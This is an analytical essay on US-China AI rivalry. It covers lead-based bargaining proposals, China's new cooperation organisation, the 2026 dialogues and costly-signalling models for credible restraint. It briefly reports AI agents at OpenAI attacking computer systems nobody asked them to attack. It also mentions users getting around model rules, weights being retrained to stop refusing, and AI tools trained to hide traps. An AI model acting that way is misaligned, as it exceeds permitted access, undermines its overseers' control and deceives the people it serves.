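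## Who proposes to set terms from an AI lead, and how has China responded?

Several people who work or have worked at leading American AI companies want the United States to widen its lead before it offers China terms. Their proposals concern AI powerful enough to change the military balance, and none specifically addresses bargaining tools.

### Win first, then offer a deal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to give its owner an advantage like that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner wanted democracies to be about two years ahead, which would let them pause development for six months at a critical moment to make their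 systems safer.

Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

Aschenbrenner thought an earlier treaty fanciful. The superpowers could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by cheating. This is a version of Powell's commitment problem, and it also applies to Aschenbrenner's own deal. China would have a strong reason to attack before an American victory, because afterwards it could not punish the United States for breaking its promise. Aschenbrenner saw this danger and hoped the deal would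 prevent a last-ditch attempt at sabotage, but he would offer it only once China had already lost.

He also said the United States had taken this path with nuclear weapons. The comparison is poor, because the main nuclear agreements came only after the American monopoly had ended.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coalition of democracies. It would keep advanced chips from its adversaries, use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with a growing group of countries that supported it. Under his plan, even adversaries would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same bargain. This resembles Ikenberry's realist bargain of benefits in return for support, but Amodei said little about limits on the coalition's strongest member.

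He returned to the idea in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A summary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a trusted coalition of the United States and its allies that would manage AI risks together, share critical supplies and tighten controls on chip exports.

### A lead of one to two years

In May 2026 Anthropic published its own plan, *2028*, which describes two possible futures and argues that American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, compared with "at least several months" at the time of publication. Most of its demands are addressed to Washington. Anthropic wants the government to stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese companies from renting banned chips in foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and punish distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

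Anthropic bases its confidence mainly on chips. It cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Testifying for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) had already told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor Washington could control.

The paper supports safety discussions with Chinese experts and says these talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. In its preferred future, that lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. The paper names no limit that the United States would accept in return.

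Anthropic also writes of locking in the lead, whereas Ikenberry's leader locks in terms because it expects to lose its lead. In the future Anthropic prefers, the American lead is still growing in 2028. A government that believed this forecast would have little reason to make concessions for rules that would protect it once it declined.

### Slower, but still ahead

By September, Amodei was worried about how fast AI was advancing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

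Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and he committed Anthropic to this at once. Second, companies in democracies, with help from their governments, would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He thought companies could slow down together without giving up the American lead.

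His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), restates the last step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". It also outlines a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Under this law, the leader would accept limits before it had won, but the limits are meant to prevent accidents and misuse, and Congress could repeal them without China's consent.

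| Proposal | What the leader would offer | What it would demand | Would it bind itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Noninterference and shared benefits | Safety rules, limits on the spread of AI | Only by a promise made after winning |
| Amodei's 2024 coalition | Shared benefits | Support from members, an end to rivals' competition | No clear limits |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Safety discussions | Cooperation on AI governance and trade | No |
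| Amodei, autumn 2026 | Coordination on safety, with chip controls kept | Compliance that others can verify | Yes, through its own laws and companies |

Others want to start preparing an agreement now. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to develop the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, then recommended using the official dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. According to the summary in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, IFP would also extend the American lead to gain time and leverage, and Beijing might find it hard to believe that the US was sincere about both aims.

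### The case against waiting for a lead

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's assumptions for the sake of argument. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know it, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the United States could build it. If Chinese spies could steal the technology, China might not need to attack, but the United States would lose its lead. Better American security would protect the lead but also make an attack more tempting.

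Victory would also be dangerous, because an AI that could defeat a great power's army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, a handful of people would have enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

Katzke and Futerman therefore model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table appears to swap the last two numbers, but this version matches their explanation.)

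If the other side holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. This threshold is low because a solo victory is worth only 2. If victory were worth 9, *p* would have to exceed 50%. If it were worth more than 10, each side would race whatever it expected the other to do, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

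They are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI, which was easier to believe in 2024. If Amodei is right that companies' AI is already building its successors, inspectors might have to tell forbidden research from ordinary product development inside the same company. A full list of data centres would also show an attacker what to target, the kind of problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

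Some campaigners want a treaty without waiting for anyone to get further ahead. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has tried to interest President Trump in leading one with China. Its name is an awkward choice, since Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until the final stage. Katzke and Futerman mention other proposals for a single international superintelligence project or a worldwide moratorium. A moratorium would give up the American lead, which some of its supporters openly accept.

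### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement is about facts nobody can yet establish. Aschenbrenner expects China to negotiate once it knows it has lost, while Katzke and Futerman think it might fight. Anthropic thinks better enforcement of chip controls would produce a lead of a year or more. Others question the value of such a lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how an edge in models turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

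Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, which narrows the difference in values. The harder question is how much danger to accept to prevent a Chinese victory. In their example, an American government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. The government considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. Someone who thought human extinction far worse than Chinese domination could accept the same probabilities and decide not to build it.

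There is also a dispute about who has the right to write the rules. Anthropic believes democratically elected governments should write them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went to a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to welcome a Chinese alternative, and said there that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

### China founds an organisation

In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai, and China's partners include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South.

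China took about a year to get from proposal to signature, compared with sixteen months for the North Atlantic Treaty. But China's task was easier than arranging mutual defence. The agreement's reported aims are to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and Xinhua mentions no limit on what any member may build.

China has therefore begun building institutions while it is behind in AI. It can attract countries that want a voice in AI governance but have no prospect of leading in AI themselves. If the United States waits until 2028 to set terms, some of the states it hopes to attract may already belong to an organisation based in Shanghai.

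### Chips and copying

On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony ...". The essay had asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as White House policy.

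The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* quoted the technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang, who said that Amodei admits slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to hold China back and widen the American lead. It also quoted Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who noted that Anthropic competes with China's open models. Both points are accurate, but they do not show whether Beijing wants better terms or no agreement, just as *Pravda*'s complaint about Baruch's stages did not show which of these Moscow wanted.

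Some Americans agree with part of the criticism. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They still want Washington to pressure China, through what they call the threat of throttling, but the goal would be a mutual deal.

Chinese officials and state media tend to call the chip controls futile. According to Anthropic, however, executives at China's leading AI companies name a shortage of computing power as one of their main constraints and blame the controls for it. If the executives are right, relief from the controls is one of the most valuable things the United States could offer.

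Anthropic has a separate grievance over distillation. It accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, and calls this industrial espionage. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Developers everywhere do use the technique, but fraudulent accounts break the American companies' terms. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that such distillation is illegal, so the law is evidently still unclear.

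A deal on copying models through distillation would be hard to separate from a deal on chips. Anthropic regards distillation as one of the ways Chinese companies make up for the chips they cannot buy. Beijing would probably want something in return for stopping it, most obviously access to those chips.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argued in July that such talks would serve American security by giving Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may have helped to persuade sceptics in Washington, but it could hardly have reassured Beijing. Soviet officials had similar reasons in 1946 to fear a survey of their uranium mines.

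The two governments discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced on 26 September that the visit had resulted in a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

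The White House announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government's announcement used "AI" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The leaders also differ on how dangerous AI is. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. The next round of talks had not taken place by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what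 would happen after an alert.

### Has Washington offered a restraint that Beijing could test?

The incident channel comes closest. If an American model caused serious harm and the news came out later, Beijing would know whether Washington had warned it. But a warning does not stop the United States from using its lead. It also requires little sacrifice, so by Kydd's reasoning even a government that meant to exploit China would probably send one.

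Anthropic's evaluators could supply better evidence, since they can see whether the company follows its own safety rules. But they have no duty to tell Beijing, and Chinese officials have little reason to trust evaluators who were given access by an American company. A company also cannot make promises for the American government.

Chip sales are much easier to verify, because Chinese buyers know whether the chips have arrived. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a share of the revenue. Beijing could verify this concession, but it was a commercial licence that Washington could withdraw, and it included no promise about future sales. Anthropic and Amodei want to rule out such sales, mainly because the chips would help China catch up. That same effect would make the sales a credible signal, since the US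 would be giving up some of its lead.

Beijing has also not publicly offered a restraint that Washington could verify. It has agreed to talk and to share warnings, and has founded an organisation with broad aims. None of this obliges Chinese companies to slow down or Chinese ministries to open their data centres to foreigners.

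## Which commitments could bind an AI leader?

Rivals might attack an AI leader to stop it from gaining overwhelming power, as Katzke and Futerman warned. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could persuade them not to. In its scenario, the United States alone acquires a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way against every rival indefinitely. Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. They are not sure that AI could ever give a state so much power, but rivals' fear of it might be enough to start a war.

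A lead in AI bargaining tools threatens nobody's survival, so we can only infer that their work applies to it. But they examine many ways an AI leader could make a promise believable, and several should work better when less is at stake.

### Four ways to back a promise

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for a government to back its words with a cost. It can tie its hands, for example by making a public commitment that its own voters will punish it for breaking. Or it can sink costs by spending money at once, for example on mobilising troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) separates two differences between these methods, when the government incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount, and combines them to give four kinds of cost.

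| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does its later conduct matter? | Example of a leader promising restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Equipping an inspection office |
| Installment | Later | No | Paying the inspectors for years |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Making a public pledge |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Leaving a deposit abroad |

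Quek was mainly interested in threats. When the United States keeps nuclear weapons at a base in Europe to show that it would fight for its allies, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep, which he puts at about $260 million a year per base, is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because their usefulness offsets part of the expense if the government that built them carries out its threat and goes to war. Patell and Guest apply the same mechanism to promises of restraint, so that a leader would recover its payment by leaving its rivals alone.

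Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. The signal had cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. A high cost made every kind of signal more believable, but a low cost helped only when it was reducible. This is encouraging for deposits. However, the participants were judging a threat by an imaginary country, and a threat can be easier to believe than a promise not to use overwhelming power.

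### Why an aggressive leader would pay too

The appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* models the problem as a short game. The leader is either restrained, and would gain nothing from trampling its rival, or aggressive. Only the leader knows which it is. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader acquires its advantage and chooses how to use it.

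Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader would lose 10 from a war now and that an aggressive leader would gain 50 from dominance. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 60, because peace saves it 10 and gives it the chance to gain 50. It will therefore match any sunk cost that a restrained leader would accept. It will also match installment costs, which the leader owes whether or not it dominates anyone, so the rival can't use either kind of spending to tell which type of leader it faces. Small first steps have the same weakness in Kydd's model.

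A penalty for breaking the promise works differently. If the penalty for trampling the rival is at least 50, even an aggressive leader has no reason to do it. The rival still doesn't know which kind of leader it faces, but it no longer needs to. Tied hands and reducible costs can both work this way if the penalty is at least as large as the prize.

Patell and Guest doubt that a fine would be enough to deter an AI leader from breaking its commitments, because of what they call the power shift problem. A fine that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. Damage to the leader's reputation probably wouldn't be enough either. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if they thought the country had gained. Foreign governments usually punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate later, but a state with a decisive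 advantage might not need their cooperation.

Intentions can also change, which they call the type shift problem. An election may replace a restrained government with an aggressive one, or the same officials may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In their model, the rival holds back only if the chance of such a change is no higher than its loss from war divided by its loss if the leader dominated it. If those losses are 10 and 100, the rival will tolerate a chance of up to 10%.

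This formula assumes that the newly aggressive government would break the promise. In the example above, a penalty of 50 or more would deter any government from doing so. Elections therefore matter most when the penalty is too small, or when a later government wants dominance more than anyone had expected.

### When partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest doubt that their measures could fully reassure a rival in the hardest case, where it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. But a real government would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether Washington would then use it against anyone.

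Suppose the rival puts each of these at 60%, given that the ones before it are true. The overall chance that the United States tramples it is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The rival will tolerate only 10%, so it attacks. If American promises lower just the last figure, from 60% to 25%, the overall chance falls to 9% and the rival waits, even though it still sees a one-in-four chance that the United States would misuse its power.

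The rival may also expect the leader's advantage to be temporary. A promise then needs to hold only until the rival catches up, which makes it easier to believe.

But reassurance can backfire. If Washington announced strict new rules for AI-derived weapons, the rival might conclude that such weapons were close. If that raised the second figure from 60% to 80%, the overall chance would be 12%, and the rival would attack after all. Patell and Guest see this risk in some of their own proposals, including tighter oversight of the Pentagon's most secret programmes, but they expect the benefits to outweigh it.

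### Speeches, model rules and Congress

Diplomacy requires the least sacrifice from a leader, but it is also the weakest evidence of intent, because nobody can check whether a president meant what he said. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Patell and Guest value regular talks mainly because they help the AI leader learn whether its other measures are working. Talks also let a rival notice when a government's aims begin to change.

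A government could also try to build restraint into AI itself. Developers publish model specifications, which describe how they want their systems to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents. A model trained on such a specification would refuse to help violate that sovereignty. Writing the rule would take little effort, although a military might object to AI that refuses orders.

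Outsiders could read a published specification and test the public version of the model, but could not test the version the armed forces use. Users often get around a model's rules, and anyone who has its weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. An obedient model might also help build a successor without those rules.

Congress could make a surprise attack harder to order. Under existing law, a president who uses force without Congress's approval must report within 48 hours and generally stop within 60 days. But the government argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. A new law could also easily fail to cover AI attacks. A 2014 reform bill, for example, covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end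 within an afternoon.

Secret operations are even harder to oversee. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice to eight senior members of Congress and keep renewing that limit. Patell and Guest suggest firmer deadlines and informing more committees. The president would lose some speed and secrecy, which could be dangerous in an emergency. A foreign government could read the new law, but it would have to trust members of Congress to enforce it in secret. The law would not stop an attack that Congress favoured.

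These measures might still lower a rival's fears a little, especially in combination. A legal obstacle at home can also survive a change of president, as with the law that makes it hard for a president to withdraw the United States from NATO.

### Chips held abroad

The most concrete penalty in *Demonstrating Restraint* is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if its owner keeps a promise. If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest therefore look for something it could leave abroad indefinitely and still use. They suggest housing many AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. Americans would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

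The host could easily check that the chips were there. The rival would have to trust the host to act on a violation, and the United States would have to trust it not to invent one. An aggressive leader could try to recover the chips by force, but if the host could destroy them as soon as an attack began, the leader would have to strike two countries at once.

The amount is a bigger problem, because the chips would have to be worth more to the United States than dominance, and it could keep making chips at home until it no longer needed the ones abroad. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts as an alternative, because AI would not make them more plentiful. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

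### Removing the option

A leader would not need a penalty if it could make trampling impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. One version is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. It would have to determine whether an attack had really taken place, and both sides would have reason to fool it. Each might even negotiate for criteria that it secretly knew how to fool. A weapon that switches itself off when it leaves a permitted area is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location.

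AI chips could also enforce the limits. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for, or block forbidden work. If two blocs did not trust each other, each could build its own security processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Using two processors might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

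Foreign representatives would watch the factories and test a sample of the chips. Testing one chip in a thousand would give them a 63% chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 doctored chips. But the technology may take several years to develop, and it would not cover chips outside the system. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Searches like these could not reveal a negotiating model used in private.

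Guarantees can also cause problems when they work. AI that cannot contribute to weapons research might be unable to do much useful science, since the same discoveries often serve both. And if engineers could force every future AI system to inherit a rule, they could also lock in a bad one.

### An offer about bargaining tools

No government has proposed the following hypothetical offer. It applies these ideas to tools for drafting treaties and finding loopholes in them, and is meant to avoid the faults of the Baruch Plan.

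| Term | What the two sides would do | Fault of the 1946 offer that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared access | The leader gives the rival a working copy of its tool now and a new one every six months, and the rival does the same if it moves ahead | The leader gave up its main advantage last |
| Joint control of updates | Both must sign any change to the mediator program they share | The leader could largely control the process |
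| Small simultaneous steps | They begin with tariffs on a few goods and exchange copies and deposits on the same day | The rival had to expose its secrets early |
| A vote for the rival | Each has half the votes on the board that runs the scheme | The rival could expect to lose every vote |
| A forfeit | Each leaves $5 billion in a third country and loses it if it cuts off access | The leader could walk away at little loss |

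The offer requires no inspection of either country's laboratories or data centres, so it avoids the danger that inspectors would reveal targets to an attacker. But the rival would still need to know that the copy of the tool it received was sound. Tests on old treaties would help, but they might not reveal whether the leader had trained the tool to miss a particular kind of trap. The rival should therefore also run every draft through its own software, much as Aarne and Petrie propose that each bloc supply its own security processor.

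A promise to share "our best model" would be worth little because the leader could secretly keep a better one. The agreement should instead require the shared tool to meet a standard that both sides can test, such as finding at least 80 of 100 loopholes they have hidden in sample treaties. This would protect the rival from the worst traps, though it would not make the two sides equal.

Joint control applies to the neutral mediator from Forethought's sketch. Aarne and Petrie suggest that updates to shared rules should need every major party's signature and expire after a few months, so that everyone stays up to date. With only two parties, either could then shut down the mediator by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the old version, but two parties can't form a majority unless both agree, so one signature would have to be enough for an extension. Either side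 could then keep an outdated mediator running but could not change it to its own advantage.

If one side secretly discovered a flaw in the mediator, it could exploit it and refuse to sign the repair. Aarne and Petrie have the same worry about chips, where a secret flaw could leave one country free while the others remained bound. The danger is smaller with a mediator, because either side can stop using it and finish the talks directly.

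Starting with commitments on tariffs for a few goods limits the damage if either side cheats, but later commitments would have to be larger to prove anything about the leader's sincerity. Arms control should come late in the sequence, if it is included at all.

With equal votes, a violator could veto its own punishment, as Baruch feared. The penalty should therefore follow a fixed rule. Patell and Guest point to a precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Under a similar rule, a leader accused of withholding its tool would lose its deposit after 30 days unless a neutral laboratory found that the copy it had supplied met the standard. Even an automatic penalty works only if governments respect it. When Britain, France and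 Germany used the Iran procedure in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

Bargaining tools differ most from a decisive strategic advantage in the size of the deposit required. Suppose sole use of the better tool is worth $4 billion a year to the leader, and the rival would need six months to replace a tool it lost. Cutting off access would gain the leader $2 billion, so a $5 billion deposit would be more than enough to deter it. If the leader instead secretly supplied an inferior copy and the rival had a 40% chance of noticing, the leader's expected loss would be $2 billion, barely enough to deter it. At a 10% chance, the deposit would have to be $20 billion, so better tests are a much cheaper protection than a bigger deposit.

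The money has to sit in a third country. If each side held the other's money, a leader that cut off access would lose its own $5 billion but could keep the rival's, so it would lose nothing overall. But few countries could easily resist American pressure to give the money back.

The leader would also want a lawful way out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for leaving a treaty that limits the computing power used to train AI, because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. A similar period would give the rival time to prepare while it still had access. But it would also let the leader leave at a few months' notice without losing its deposit, so the terms would bind it only weakly. A longer notice period would bind both sides more firmly but make the leader less willing to sign.

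### Would the leader still sign?

Governments dislike giving up their freedom to change course. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) argues that states did not really tie their hands during the Cold War, even when scholars thought they had, because they feared that a binding promise would drag them into the wrong war. The North Atlantic Treaty fits this view because it lets each member decide how to respond to an attack. The objection is weaker for a promise to share a drafting tool, which cannot drag anyone into a war. But a president might still see no reason to accept a penalty for breaking the promise if the United States could share the tool without one.

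Whether a leader should sign a commitment to share its bargaining tool depends mostly on how long it expects to stay ahead. Suppose that the scheme saves each side $2 billion a year by preventing failed talks and disputes, and that sharing costs the leader $4 billion for every year in which it would otherwise have had the better tool. Over ten years, the leader saves $20 billion, so it should sign if it expects to be ahead for less than five of them. Sharing would cost it $12 billion if it would have led for three years, and $40 billion if it would have led for all ten. A government that doubted its lead would have another reason to sign, because the rival would have to share its tool too if it moved ahead.

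Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer to promise not to threaten others, and lagging states to want a guarantee that they will not fall far behind. The offer gives the rival something close to that guarantee, but only for one type of software. This limit makes the offer much easier for a leader to accept than equality in AI as a whole.

Giving a rival a copy of the tool would also mean giving it the model that the tool runs on. If that were one of the best American models, the rival could use it for hacking or weapons research, and a government that restricts chip sales to China is very unlikely to hand it over. The leader could instead build the tool on a model that anyone can already download. This would leak no secrets, but the rival could probably build something similar itself, so sharing the tool would prove little about the leader's intentions.

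Giving the rival access over the internet would protect the model, but the leader could cut off that access or read what the rival typed. The secure chips that Aarne and Petrie describe might solve both problems. The rival could run the model privately on its own machines without being able to extract the weights, and the leader could not take the model back. Until such chips exist, the leader cannot share its best tool without risking that the rival will extract the weights of its best model.
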